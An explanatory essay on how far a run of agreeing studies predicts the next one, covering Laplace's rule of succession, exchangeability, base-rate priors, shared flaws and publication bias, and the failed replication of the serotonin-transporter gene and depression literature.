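# How far a consistent run of studies should fix expectations about the next one, and what replication records add

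## What a run of agreeing studies predicts on the simplest assumptions

Several hospitals may test the same drug, or several laboratories may measure the effect of the same gene, and sometimes all of their results agree. Anyone who then has to plan a further study, approve the drug or advise a patient needs to estimate what the next result will be. They can use the agreeing studies themselves and the replication record of the wider field, which is how often findings of the same general kind held up when somebody repeated the work with new data. The reasoning that combines these two kinds of evidence goes back to the eighteenth century, and a simple case shows how it works.

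Suppose five trials have compared a new drug for high blood pressure with a placebo, and in all five the patients on the drug ended with lower blood pressure than those on the placebo. A sixth trial is about to finish.

### Three forecasts about the sixth trial

Suppose that in the first trial, patients on the drug ended 5 points lower, on average, than patients on the placebo. That difference is the trial's effect estimate. A second trial of the same size would give a somewhat different estimate even if nothing else changed, because chance affects which patients enrol and which of them get the drug. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. Suppose it is 2 points here; a trial with four times as many patients would halve it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the drug did nothing. In this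 trial it is about 0.012. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below a set threshold, usually 0.05, which in a trial like this one takes an estimate of at least about 3.9 points.

Power is the probability that a study gives a significant result, given the true size of the effect. A replication repeats an earlier study with new data to see whether the finding holds. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Pooling five trials like the first would reduce the standard error of the average effect from 2 points to about 0.9, but a sixth trial of the same size would still have a standard error of about 2 points.

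People who expect the sixth trial to "agree" may mean that its estimate will favour the drug, that its result will be significant, or that it will show a benefit of about the same size. If the drug truly lowers blood pressure by exactly 5 points and the sixth trial also has a standard error of 2, the probability that its estimate will favour the drug is above 99%. The probability of a significant result, which is the trial's power, is about 71%, and the probability that the estimate will land within one point of 5 is only about 38%. If the drug does nothing, these probabilities are 50%, 2.5% (counting only significant results in the drug's favour) and about 2%.

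Agreement in direction is therefore the easiest result to forecast correctly, but it is also the weakest evidence. Five independent trials of a useless drug would all lean in its favour one time in 32, but all five would be statistically significant in its favour only about once in a hundred million tries. When one reader reports that a finding replicated and another denies it, they may be applying different criteria to the same numbers.

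### Hume's objection and Laplace's answer

Any forecast of a sixth trial from five past ones is an inductive inference, which goes from observed cases to an unobserved one. The philosopher David Hume (1748), in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked what justifies such inferences. Bread had nourished him before, for example, but he could find no argument to show that the next loaf must do so too.

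Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's reasoning as a dilemma. An argument from experience to the next case needs the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish that premise, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it. For the drug, this means that the five results do not entail the sixth. A field's replication record has the same problem, since it is also a list of past cases used to predict new ones.

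In practice, Hume was satisfied with learning from experience, and he wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute its authority. But he raised a second puzzle that bears directly on runs of studies. People draw a confident conclusion from a hundred uniform cases that they would not draw from one, although the hundred are no different from the one. He could not find the reasoning that makes repetition matter.

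Probability theory can explain why repetition counts as evidence, so long as the conclusion is a degree of confidence and not a certainty. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the method with an urn holding two balls, each either black or white. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. If both balls are white, this result was certain. If one is white and one black, it had a probability of 1/4. Laplace took the two possibilities to be equally likely beforehand, so after the draws they stand in the ratio of 1 to 1/4, which gives "both white" a probability of 4/5 and "one of each" 1/5. The probability that a third draw is white is then 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10. Each further white draw makes the mixed urn less probable and another white draw more probable.

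The drug calls for the same calculation with more possibilities. Let p be the unknown probability that a trial of this drug counts as a success, by whichever of the three criteria one has chosen. Laplace's assumption was that, before any results come in, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call a distribution of this kind, fixed before seeing the data, a prior, and they call this particular one the uniform prior. After five successes in five trials each value of p gets a weight proportional to p⁵, the probability of that run if p is the true value. The forecast for the sixth trial is the weighted average of p:

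∫p⁶dp ÷ ∫p⁵dp = (1/7) ÷ (1/6) = 6/7, or about 86%.

After s successes in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of a success on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. The rule gives 1/2 with no results, 2/3 after a single success, and 21/22 after twenty successes in twenty trials.

The rule needs a yes-or-no definition of success, and its forecast changes with the definition. Suppose all five estimates favoured the drug but only three were significant. The probability is then 6/7 that the sixth will favour the drug and 4/7 that it will be significant. Forecasting the size of the sixth estimate requires meta-analysis, because size can't be reduced to a count of successes.

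The probability that the next trial succeeds is also easily confused with the probability that success is more likely than not. Zabell's history of the subject, *The Rule of Succession* (1989), explains that Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on this problem after Bayes's death, calculated the second. Under the uniform prior, five successes in five trials make it about 98% probable that p is above one half, but they still leave a one in seven chance that the sixth trial of the drug fails.

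Laplace's own illustration has often been ridiculed. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise again the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Critics often left out his next sentence, which says that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The rule measures what repetition alone supports, for someone who knows nothing else about the matter. *Formal Logic* (1847), by the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, likewise describes the rule's probabilities as minimums that other knowledge may raise. For a drug, a well-understood mechanism of action is a reason to go above 6/7, but a long list of similar drugs that failed is a reason to go below it.

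### Exchangeability, and what breaks it

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old example where the rule fails. A child of ten has survived ten years out of ten, so the rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the child will live another year. A man of eighty has survived eighty out of eighty, so the rule gives him a higher probability, 81/82. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is absurd because the years of a human life are not interchangeable. Everybody knows in advance that a person is more likely to die in the eighty-first year than in the eleventh.

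This example violates exchangeability, a condition stated by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A sequence of results is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of the results. For example, someone who expects one failure in six trials of a drug considers it equally likely to be the first, the fourth or the last. Studies are therefore exchangeable when, before seeing the results, one has no reason to expect any of them to differ from the others.

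Exchangeable results need not be independent. Tosses of a coin with a known bias are independent, so the first five carry no information about the sixth. The merit of a new drug is unknown, so each result changes opinion about the drug and therefore about the next trial. De Finetti proved that someone who judges an unlimited sequence of yes-or-no results exchangeable must, to be consistent, forecast as though each result came from tossing the same coin, whose bias is unknown. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, summarises the theorem as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. Laplace's rule is the case in which every bias is equally likely at the start. The rule can also hold when the number of trials is limited, as it is for any drug. As Zabell recounts, the philosopher C. D. Broad considered in 1918 someone who draws balls from a finite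 urn without putting them back, starting from equal probabilities for every possible mixture of colours. He found that the probability of another success after n successes is again (n + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the size of the urn.

Exchangeability is a judgement about what somebody knows. De Finetti, quoted in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, held that the similarity of the trials enters the reasoning only so far as it influences an individual's probabilities. In Zabell's account, exchangeability replaced an older and vaguer picture of nature as a great urn from which scientists draw observations. That picture does not fit clinical trials, because investigators choose where to run them and whom to enrol, often after reading the earlier results. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, on methods that allow the true effect to differ between studies, likewise calls it a common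 misinterpretation to suppose that the studies themselves are a sample from a population of studies.

*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* notes that studies in one meta-analysis commonly differ in the age and health of the participants, the country, the exposure and the length of follow-up. If nobody can tell in advance which of these differences will raise the effect and which will lower it, the studies may still be exchangeable, although their true effects differ. The choice of quantity to compare also matters. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* describes trials of two dental treatments for bone defects around teeth. Some trials enrolled patients with deeper defects and some had more skilled investigators, so the raw improvement on either treatment is not comparable across trials, but the difference between the two treatments within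 each trial may be.

Exchangeability fails when there is a known reason for the next study to come out differently. Three such reasons are common in medicine.

- The population changes. If the five trials enrolled adults under 65 and the sixth enrols people over 80 with kidney disease, there are grounds to expect another result. Even the same treatment in two ordinary hospitals may do better in one of them, because of features of the hospital or the community that nobody measured, as *A Two-Stage Method for Extending Inferences From a Collection of Trials* points out.
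- The dose changes. Five successes at 20 milligrams are only indirect evidence about 5 milligrams.
- The design changes. Five small trials in which doctors knew who was taking the drug do not form one sequence with a large trial in which nobody knew.

Time can have the same effect without any change in the protocol. Bacteria may become resistant to an antibiotic after its first trials succeed, even though the drug looks exactly as it did then. This is close to Hume's worry that a thing's hidden nature may change while its appearance stays the same. Laplace similarly wrote that if somebody swaps the coin at every throw, the past can shed no light on the future.

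No test can confirm that exchangeability holds for a set of studies. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* makes this point about meta-analysis, where exchangeability requires the trials to be similar in every factor that modifies the effect. More studies of the same kind do not help. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) illustrate why in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, using an example adapted from the philosopher Karl Popper. An observer who looks for swans only in Raleigh, North Carolina, sees only white ones. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. Both predict every observation perfectly, so by Bayes's rule the ratio of their probabilities stays the same however many swans the observer counts.

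The drug trials can have the same structure. Suppose that before any trial a doctor gives a 60% probability to the drug working at all ages, 20% to its working only in people under 65, and 20% to its doing nothing. All five trials enrol people under 65. For simplicity, assume that a drug that works in those patients shows a benefit in every trial, and that a useless drug shows one in half of trials. After five favourable results the probabilities are about 74%, 25% and 1%. The run has nearly ruled out the possibility that the drug does nothing. But the first hypothesis is still three times as probable as the second, as it was before the trials, and a hundred more trials in younger people could not raise the probability that the drug works in older people above 75%. Popper thought results of this kind were fatal to probabilistic accounts of induction. A more modest conclusion is that finding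 out whether the drug works in older patients requires a trial in older patients.

### Replacing the uniform prior with a base rate

Even if the studies are exchangeable, the figure of 6/7 depends on the uniform prior, which poorly describes what people know in most fields. That prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally common, so it implies that, before any results, half of all studies on a new topic will succeed. A field's record may be quite different. Suppose, for illustration, that only 40% of studies across many comparable topics succeeded. That share is a base rate, which is how often something happens in a reference class (the group of cases the rate comes from), before anyone examines the particular case. Measured replication rates vary with the field and the criterion used, and choosing the reference class is a separate difficulty.

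The standard tool for this is the beta distribution, a family of curves that describe an unknown proportion. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix the curve, and its average is a/(a + b). They behave like imaginary results that one adds to the real ones, a successes and b failures, so that after s successes in n studies the forecast for the next study is

(a + s)/(a + b + n).

Laplace's uniform prior is Beta(1,1), so setting a = b = 1 gives his rule. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the general form of this formula for any number of possible outcomes.

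Many beta distributions have an average of 40%, but they give different predictions after five successes in five trials. Beta(2,3) gives (2 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 7/10, while Beta(20,30) gives (20 + 5)/(50 + 5) = 25/55, or about 0.45. Two people could therefore agree about the base rate and the five trials but disagree about whether the sixth will probably succeed.

The two priors differ in how much the chance of success varies between topics. Under Beta(2,3), it lies between about 7% and 81% for 95% of topics, so there are many topics on which studies usually succeed, and five successes in a row are a strong sign that this is one of them. Under Beta(20,30), the same range is only about 27% to 54%. Hardly any topics have a high success rate, so a run of five is mostly luck.

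| Prior | Average chance of success | Range covering 95% of topics | Forecast after 1 success in 1 | After 5 in 5 | After 20 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| Beta(2,3) | 40% | 7% to 81% | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| Beta(20,30) | 40% | 27% to 54% | 41% | 45% | 57% |

The forecast is an average of the base rate, weighted by a + b, and the success rate in the run, weighted by n. With Beta(2,3) and five straight successes the weights are equal, so the forecast is 70%, halfway between 40% and 100%. With Beta(20,30) the base rate has ten times the weight of the run, and it would take fifty straight successes to reach 70%. De Finetti showed that with enough observations the forecast settles near the observed frequency almost regardless of the prior, but five trials are far too few for that.

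A replication rate alone doesn't show whether a field's findings differ in reliability or all have the same chance of replicating. Suppose researchers in two fields repeated every finding once, and 40% of the attempts succeeded in each field. In the first field, 40% of the findings replicate every time and the rest never do. In the second, every finding has a 40% chance of replicating on each attempt. One successful replication in the first field guarantees that the next attempt will succeed, while in the second the chance is still 40% even after five successes in a row.

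A second attempt at each finding would tell them apart. Among the findings that succeeded once, all would succeed again in the first field and 40% in the second. Under Beta(2,3) the figure would be 50%, and under Beta(20,30) about 41%. Combining a general replication rate with a particular run therefore requires some evidence of how consistently studies of the same topic agree, which a survey that repeats each finding only once cannot provide.

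### Why no finite run justifies certainty

Under every beta prior, the forecast for the next study approaches 100% as successes accumulate but never reaches it. The remaining doubt is clearer in forecasts that cover several studies. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next k studies will all succeed, after n successes in n, is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After five successes, the next six have a 6/12, or one-half, chance of all succeeding. In general, a perfect run of n studies has only an even chance of being followed by n + 1 more successes. De Morgan gave the case of 100 confirming instances with 1,000 still to examine, where the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest conforming. As k grows, the probability falls towards zero, so under this rule the claim that every future study will succeed has probability zero.

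Many people have found this too pessimistic, and some scientific laws do seem to warrant more confidence. Zabell describes two replies. Price, Laplace and De Morgan accepted the result and held that no finite experience supports a claim about all time to come. The other reply is to change the prior. In 1919 the mathematicians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys observed that the uniform prior gives any claim that something always holds zero probability from the start, so no evidence can raise it. Zabell agrees, and notes that such a prior expresses certainty that a universal claim is false rather than ignorance about it.

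In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane worked through a prior that gives a probability of one half to "always", here the hypothesis that every study succeeds, and spreads the other half evenly over all values of p. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that after n successes in n studies, the probability of "always" rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2) and the probability that the next study fails falls to 1/(n + 2)². After five successes in five, there is a 6/7 chance that studies of the drug always succeed and a 48/49 chance, or about 98%, that the sixth will. The chance that the next six all succeed is 13/14, compared with one half when the whole prior is spread evenly over p.

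Haldane's forecasts are much more confident than Laplace's, though they also fall short of certainty. A good part of that confidence comes from the opening assumption. If someone starts by giving "always" a probability of 10% instead of 50%, the same five successes raise it to only 40%, and the probability of success in the sixth trial is about 91%. If success means a significant result, clinical research seldom justifies even that 10%. The trials of the blood pressure drug had a power of about 71%, so a reader who knew exactly how well the drug worked still could not put the chance of a significant sixth trial any higher.

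All of these calculations also treat the five trials as separate observations. If one shared flaw produced all five results, such as a faulty blood pressure monitor that every team bought from the same supplier, those results are no evidence about a sixth trial that uses a sound monitor. The forecast for that trial returns to its value before the run began, which is 50% on Laplace's prior and 40% on either of the others.

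## Whether agreeing studies count as independent evidence

Readers seldom know whether a run of studies shares a flaw, such as the faulty monitor in the blood pressure trials, and can only guess how likely one is. Even a small chance of a shared flaw removes most of the weight of a long run, and it removes more as the run gets longer.

### A 5% chance of a shared flaw

A study is positive here if its result is statistically significant in the expected direction. Suppose each study has 80% power and, if there is no effect, a 2.5% chance of being positive. One positive result is then 32 times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not (0.8 ÷ 0.025). If the studies' results are linked only by whether the effect is real, these ratios multiply, so five positive results are over 30 million (32⁵) times as probable if the effect is real.

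Now add a 5% chance that all the studies share a flaw that makes every one of them positive, whatever the truth. Five positives can then come from the flaw or from the ordinary working of sound studies:

- if the effect is real, their probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.361;
- if there is no effect, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.025⁵, or about 0.050.

The ratio drops from over 30 million to about 7. Under the same assumptions, a single positive study gives a ratio of about 11, so the five together are weaker evidence than the first alone.

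The ratio peaks at 13, after two positive studies. By then chance is no longer a serious explanation, which leaves a real effect or the flaw. Further positives favour the flaw, because studies with 80% power should sometimes miss a real effect. Twenty sound studies of a real effect would all come out positive only about 1.2% of the time, whereas twenty flawed ones always would. After twenty straight positives the ratio is about 1.2, so the run provides almost no evidence of a real effect.

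Assuming that 20% of the effects studied in this field are real, the last two columns below give the probability that the next study will be positive, first if it uses the same methods as the run and then if it is free of the flaw.

| Positives in a row | Ratio favouring a real effect | Probability the effect is real | Next study of the same kind | Next study free of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
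| 0 | 1 | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| 1 | 11 | 73% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 13 | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| 5 | 7.2 | 64% | 89% | 52% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 43% | 94% | 36% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 23% | 99% | 21% |

A consistent run can predict further studies of the same kind well and still be a poor guide to a study without the flaw. After five positives, the next study of the same kind has about an 89% chance of being positive, but a study without the flaw has only about a 52% chance. After twenty, another study of the same kind is almost certain to be positive, while the chance for one without the flaw has fallen nearly back to its initial 18%.

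Larger studies don't help much. Even if they were large enough never to miss a real effect, the ratio could not rise above 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 to 1, however many of them agreed.

A negative result among the positives strengthens the evidence. If four out of five studies are positive, there can't be a flaw that makes every study positive, and the ratio rises to about 215,000. If the flaw instead makes each study positive only 95% of the time, the ratio is about 39 for four positives out of five and about 9 for five out of five, so the mixed record is still the stronger evidence.

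This suspicion applies when every study is statistically significant, but not when every study merely points in the same direction, because nearly every trial of a drug that works as well as the blood pressure drug will show some benefit.

### Agreement that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through several problems with the same structure. One is a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick the culprit out of a line of people. The paper uses experiments with staged crimes to set the chance that a witness identifies a guilty suspect at 52% and the chance that a witness picks an innocent one at 13%. It assumes that 1% of parades are biased, for instance because the suspect is the only person who fits the description, and that each witness in a biased parade has a 90% chance of picking the suspect.

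If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt rises with each of the first three unanimous witnesses, then falls with each further one, and never reaches 95%. When only one identity parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The paper connects this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. In a model of such a court, the probability of guilt falls as the judges approach unanimity. The model uses error rates from modern juries and an arbitrary 95% chance of a guilty vote in a biased trial, so it only shows that the rule could have made statistical sense.

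Their last example comes from cryptography, where software checks whether a large number is prime by repeating a test that can mistakenly pass a composite number. Each repetition cuts the chance of a mistake to a quarter or less, so enough of them should bring it down to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error can make the program pass every number. The probability of such an error over a month is around 10⁻¹³, which is about 2⁸⁰ times larger than the intended risk, and more repetitions don't reduce it.

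Gunn and colleagues also considered a flaw that weakens a test without making it useless. In that case, confidence falls as unanimous results accumulate, because the flaw becomes more probable, but it later rises again, because even a weak test becomes conclusive if repeated often enough. The loss is permanent only when flawed studies would report the same result whether or not the effect existed.

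### Where false agreement comes from

Publication bias comes closest to the model. Authors are more likely to write up positive results than negative ones, and journals are more likely to accept them, so the published studies may all be positive while negative ones go unpublished. The published run then predicts the result of the next published study, but it is a poorer guide to a trial that will be published whatever it finds.

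Publication bias alone can't easily produce a run of agreeing studies. If there is no effect and each study has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, it takes about 200 studies on average to yield five positives, and somebody would probably notice the other 195. Flexible analysis makes this much easier. A team that tests six unrelated outcomes and reports the best one has about a 14% chance of a false positive, so five positives take only about 36 studies on average. Researchers can also choose among subgroups, follow-up times and rules for excluding patients. They may do so in good faith, since a choice that produces a clear result tends to look sensible afterwards.

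Studies can also agree because they share a confounder, even without selective reporting or flexible analysis. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, or is otherwise tied to both. Suppose a genetic variant is more common in one ancestral group, and doctors diagnose depression more often in that group because its members have better access to care. Every study that ignores ancestry in this population will link the variant with depression. Larger studies will estimate the link more precisely, even though the variant doesn't cause depression.

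Agreement can also come from a shared laboratory, instrument or sponsor. Claveau and Grenier stress in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this sharing is a matter of degree. A second result from the same team with a different apparatus is more independent than one with the same apparatus, but less independent than one from another team with another apparatus. Even two teams with different apparatus may rely on the same mistaken assumption or publish under the same pressure for positive results, so counting laboratories is only a rough way to count independent studies.

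### Looking for missing and excess results

Researchers can often detect publication bias with a funnel plot, because small negative studies are the most likely to go unpublished. The plot shows each study as a point, with its estimated effect on one axis and its size or precision on the other. Results scatter widely among small studies and lie close together among large ones, so an unbiased collection looks like a symmetrical funnel. If the small unfavourable studies are missing, one side of the wide end is empty, and the average of the remaining studies is too favourable.

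Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, turned the visual check into a calculation. They used odds ratios, which are the odds of an event, such as death, in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. For each trial, they divided the logarithm of the odds ratio by its standard error and plotted the result against the trial's precision, which is one divided by the standard error. Small trials lie near zero on both scales. If small and large trials estimate the same effect, a straight line fitted to the points passes through the origin. If small trials show systematically larger benefits, the line misses the origin by a distance that measures the asymmetry.

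Egger and colleagues checked funnel plots for asymmetry on eight topics where a large trial had followed a meta-analysis of smaller ones. The large trial agreed with the meta-analysis on four topics, and none of those four plots was asymmetrical. On the other four, the meta-analysis had been too optimistic, and three of the plots were asymmetrical. The fourth meta-analysis included only six trials, and its plot became asymmetrical once nine later trials were added. Eight topics are a small sample, but the result is consistent with asymmetry often being a sign of an inflated average. Egger and colleagues then found asymmetry in 14 of 37 meta-analyses from leading medical journals and in 5 of 38 from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

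An asymmetrical funnel plot can have causes other than publication bias. Small trials may enrol sicker patients who benefit more, deliver the treatment more carefully or have weaker methods, and chance can also produce asymmetry. A symmetrical plot provides only limited reassurance, because tests for asymmetry have little power when there are few studies and can't detect a flaw that shifts small and large studies by the same amount, as a shared confounder may do.

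The excess-significance test checks whether a set of studies has too many positive results, whatever the studies' sizes. In *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) assume a plausible size for the true effect and calculate each study's power to detect it. The sum of these powers is the expected number of significant results. If the observed number is much larger, selective publication, selective analysis or fabrication has probably favoured significant results. In an earlier abstract, they called this tendency "significance-chasing bias".

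With 80% power, twenty studies should produce about sixteen significant results, so twenty out of twenty would be a clear excess. Five studies should produce four, but all five will be significant about a third of the time even without bias, so the test for excess significance can't flag a perfect run of five. Because of this weakness, Ioannidis and Trikalinos proposed applying the test across many related meta-analyses at once. They found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large meta-analyses of clinical trials, and an excess across ten meta-analyses of neuroleptics, which are drugs for schizophrenia. They described the test as exploratory and warned that its result may depend on its assumptions.

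Critics have concentrated on those assumptions. The obvious choice for the true effect is the average from the meta-analysis. If bias has inflated that average, the calculated power and the expected number of significant results are also too high, and the test misses a genuine excess. Real differences in the effect between studies also distort the calculation. For some years nobody had checked the test's performance in simulations, and Cochrane did not recommend it for ordinary meta-analyses.

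The psychologist Uri Simonsohn raised different objections in 2012, after others had begun to apply the test to single papers that reported several experiments. Anyone who tests many papers and reports only the suspicious ones is selecting results too. And missing results do not show that the effect is absent, since negative studies of a real effect can also go missing. This second point applies to funnel plots as well. Both methods give reasons to distrust the size of an average, but neither can predict how a sound study would turn out.

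### Whether varied evidence confirms more

The natural remedy for a shared flaw is to use studies that could not share it. If each of the five studies has an independent 5% chance of being flawed, each positive result favours a real effect by about 11 to 1. Because the flaws are independent, the ratios multiply again, to about 160,000 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 when the studies shared one possible flaw.

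The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. The philosophers Stephan Hartmann and Luc Bovens (2001) found exceptions, in which a hypothesis gains more support from one instrument than from several independent ones. Their *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* compares several ways of testing a hypothesis with instruments that are not fully reliable. In their model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth, and an unreliable one gives positive reports at random.

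Two positive reports from the same instrument can be stronger evidence than two from separate instruments. Suppose that each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, that a reliable one is always right, and that an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive reports from one instrument then have a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232, if the hypothesis is true and 0.032 if it is false, a ratio of 7.25. For two separate instruments, the ratio is only about 5.1. Repetition does better here because an unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives, so the second report is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

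The result depends on treating unreliability as randomness. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random instrument with a systematically biased one, which keeps reporting in the same direction. In the example, a second positive report from the same instrument then adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 2.25, the value of one report. Two separate instruments still give 5.1, so varied evidence provides stronger support. A faulty blood pressure monitor that always reads low on the treated patients is much more like Claveau's instrument than like Bovens and Hartmann's, so the original counterexample has little force for clinical trials.

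Even in Claveau's repaired model, more varied evidence can support a hypothesis less when the instruments are partly independent, though only if they are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier then found such failures with much more reliable sources, by distinguishing how reliable a source is from which consequence of the hypothesis it tests.

One of their examples can be put in medical terms. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. The disease produces a rash in a third of patients and, independently, a blood abnormality in a third, and each sign appears in 1% of people without the disease. One examiner, who is 75% likely to be reliable, checks for the signs. An unreliable examiner reports either every sign or none, and there is about an 8% chance that this examiner is the kind who reports every sign. When the examiner reports the rash, the probability of disease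 rises to 79%, and a second report of the rash doesn't change it. If the second report is of the blood abnormality instead, the probability falls to 67%.

The more varied evidence is weaker here because only one in nine patients with the disease has both signs, while a biased examiner would always report both. The first report raises the probability that the examiner is biased from 8% to 39%, and the second raises it to 67%. Twenty positives in a row raise the same suspicion.

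Claveau and Grenier calculated whether testing slightly more varied consequences strengthens the evidence under many combinations of reliability, bias and diagnostic accuracy. In roughly 28% of these combinations, it does not. That is a share of mathematical possibilities, not of real investigations. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is a useful rule of thumb with frequent exceptions.

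Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, made the model of the sources more realistic. Its reliable studies make random errors, and its biased ones lean towards a positive report without always giving it. The thesis still fails in some cases, but far fewer, and it holds in most realistic ones, where biased instruments are very biased. Their *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* gives sponsorship as an example of bias, because a company's own study may be more likely to report that its drug is safe and effective. Repeating the same set-up can beat varying it only if a biased study separates true hypotheses from false ones better than a reliable one does. A flawed study in the five-study model can't do this, because it reports a positive result whether or not the hypothesis is true. If a flaw of that kind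 is suspected, a different sort of study is the better next step.

### The serotonin-transporter gene and depression

Psychiatric genetics had a long run of encouraging studies and later a much larger test. The gene SLC6A4 codes for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants block. Part of the gene's control region, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version, and the short version reduces production of the transporter. In the 1990s several small studies linked this difference to depression. Other studies did not find the link.

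In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported an explanation for the inconsistency. Stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried the short version, so the gene might matter only in combination with stress. Researchers had cited that paper more than 8,000 times by 2018. In *5-HTTLPR* (2019), an essay on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a literature of some 450 studies. They included a meta-analysis in which the gene predicted patients' response to antidepressants, with a p-value of 0.0001, and an analysis that found genetic testing before treatment cost-effective.

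In 2011 Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment across psychiatry. The interaction was significant in 96% of the first reports and 27% of the replication attempts. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones, a pattern that makes a funnel plot asymmetrical.

The number of positive results was also too high for the size of the studies. The median study had 345 participants, and 65% of the 103 studies reported positive results. In Naomi Wray and colleagues' 2018 genome-wide study of depression, the strongest variant raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 34,100 people. A study of 345 people would detect an effect of that size about 6% of the time, so about six of the 103 studies should have been positive. The comparison is rough because the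 studies looked for interactions and covered other conditions besides depression, but the gap is far too wide for those differences to explain.

This run included some negative results, so a flaw that makes every study positive can't explain it. Selective reporting, however, only makes positive results more common, so it can be present even when many results are negative. An occasional negative result is therefore less reassuring in a real literature than in the simple model.

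Researchers disagree about whether the literature also presented its results too favourably. According to *Bias in the measurement of bias* (2016), a letter in *Psychological Medicine*, Ymkje Anna de Vries and colleagues argued that abstracts often cast negative findings on this gene as positive, and that papers with a positive focus were cited more often. The letter argues that four choices of method biased that analysis, and that most of the papers did disclose their mixed and negative results.

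In one of two large tests that followed, Robert Culverhouse and colleagues brought together research groups that had disagreed and had them reanalyse their data in the same way, under a plan fixed in advance. *5-HTTLPR× stress hypothesis* (2017), a letter about that work, reports that across 31 studies and 38,802 people of European ancestry, the gene did not change the association between stress and depression. WashU Medicine, the medical school where part of the team worked, reported that the groups reached a consensus once they all looked at the data in the same way. Such a combined analysis removes flexible analysis and much of the selective reporting, but it keeps many of the original participants.

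The other test covered far more people. *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses* (Border, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) is a letter defending the test against critics. Border and colleagues had picked the 18 genes most often studied in connection with depression. They registered their main analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, many of them from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers.

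Border and colleagues found no significant association between 5-HTTLPR and any of the measures of depression, and no interaction with any of the kinds of adversity. Only one of the 16 variants they tested, in a different gene, passed their lenient threshold, and its effect was tiny. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. The data could reveal real influences, since childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.66. Border and colleagues calculated that they had more than 99.99% power to detect a direct genetic effect of the size earlier studies commonly reported.

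Suzanne Vrshek-Schallhorn and colleagues replied in *Large Sample Sizes Cannot Compensate for Mismeasured Environments in Gene-by-Environment Research* that the large study may have a flaw of its own. They argued that a few yes-or-no questions measure stress badly. By one estimate, questionnaires capture only 16% of the variation that a careful interview would record. They also argued that a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error, and that conflicts with other people may interact with the gene in one direction while other stresses interact in the opposite one, so pooling the two could hide both effects.

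Border and colleagues answered the first point with simulations. Even with that much error in the measures of both stress and depression, they had over 90% power to detect interactions that would count as modest in this literature. They replied to the second that opposite interactions would in most cases leave a direct effect of the gene, and that even a perfect cancellation would make depression scores more variable in some genetic groups than in others. They found neither a direct effect nor that difference in variability. They also pointed out that the hypothesis had grown more complicated after each failure, from a direct effect, to an effect under stress, to opposite effects under different kinds of stress.

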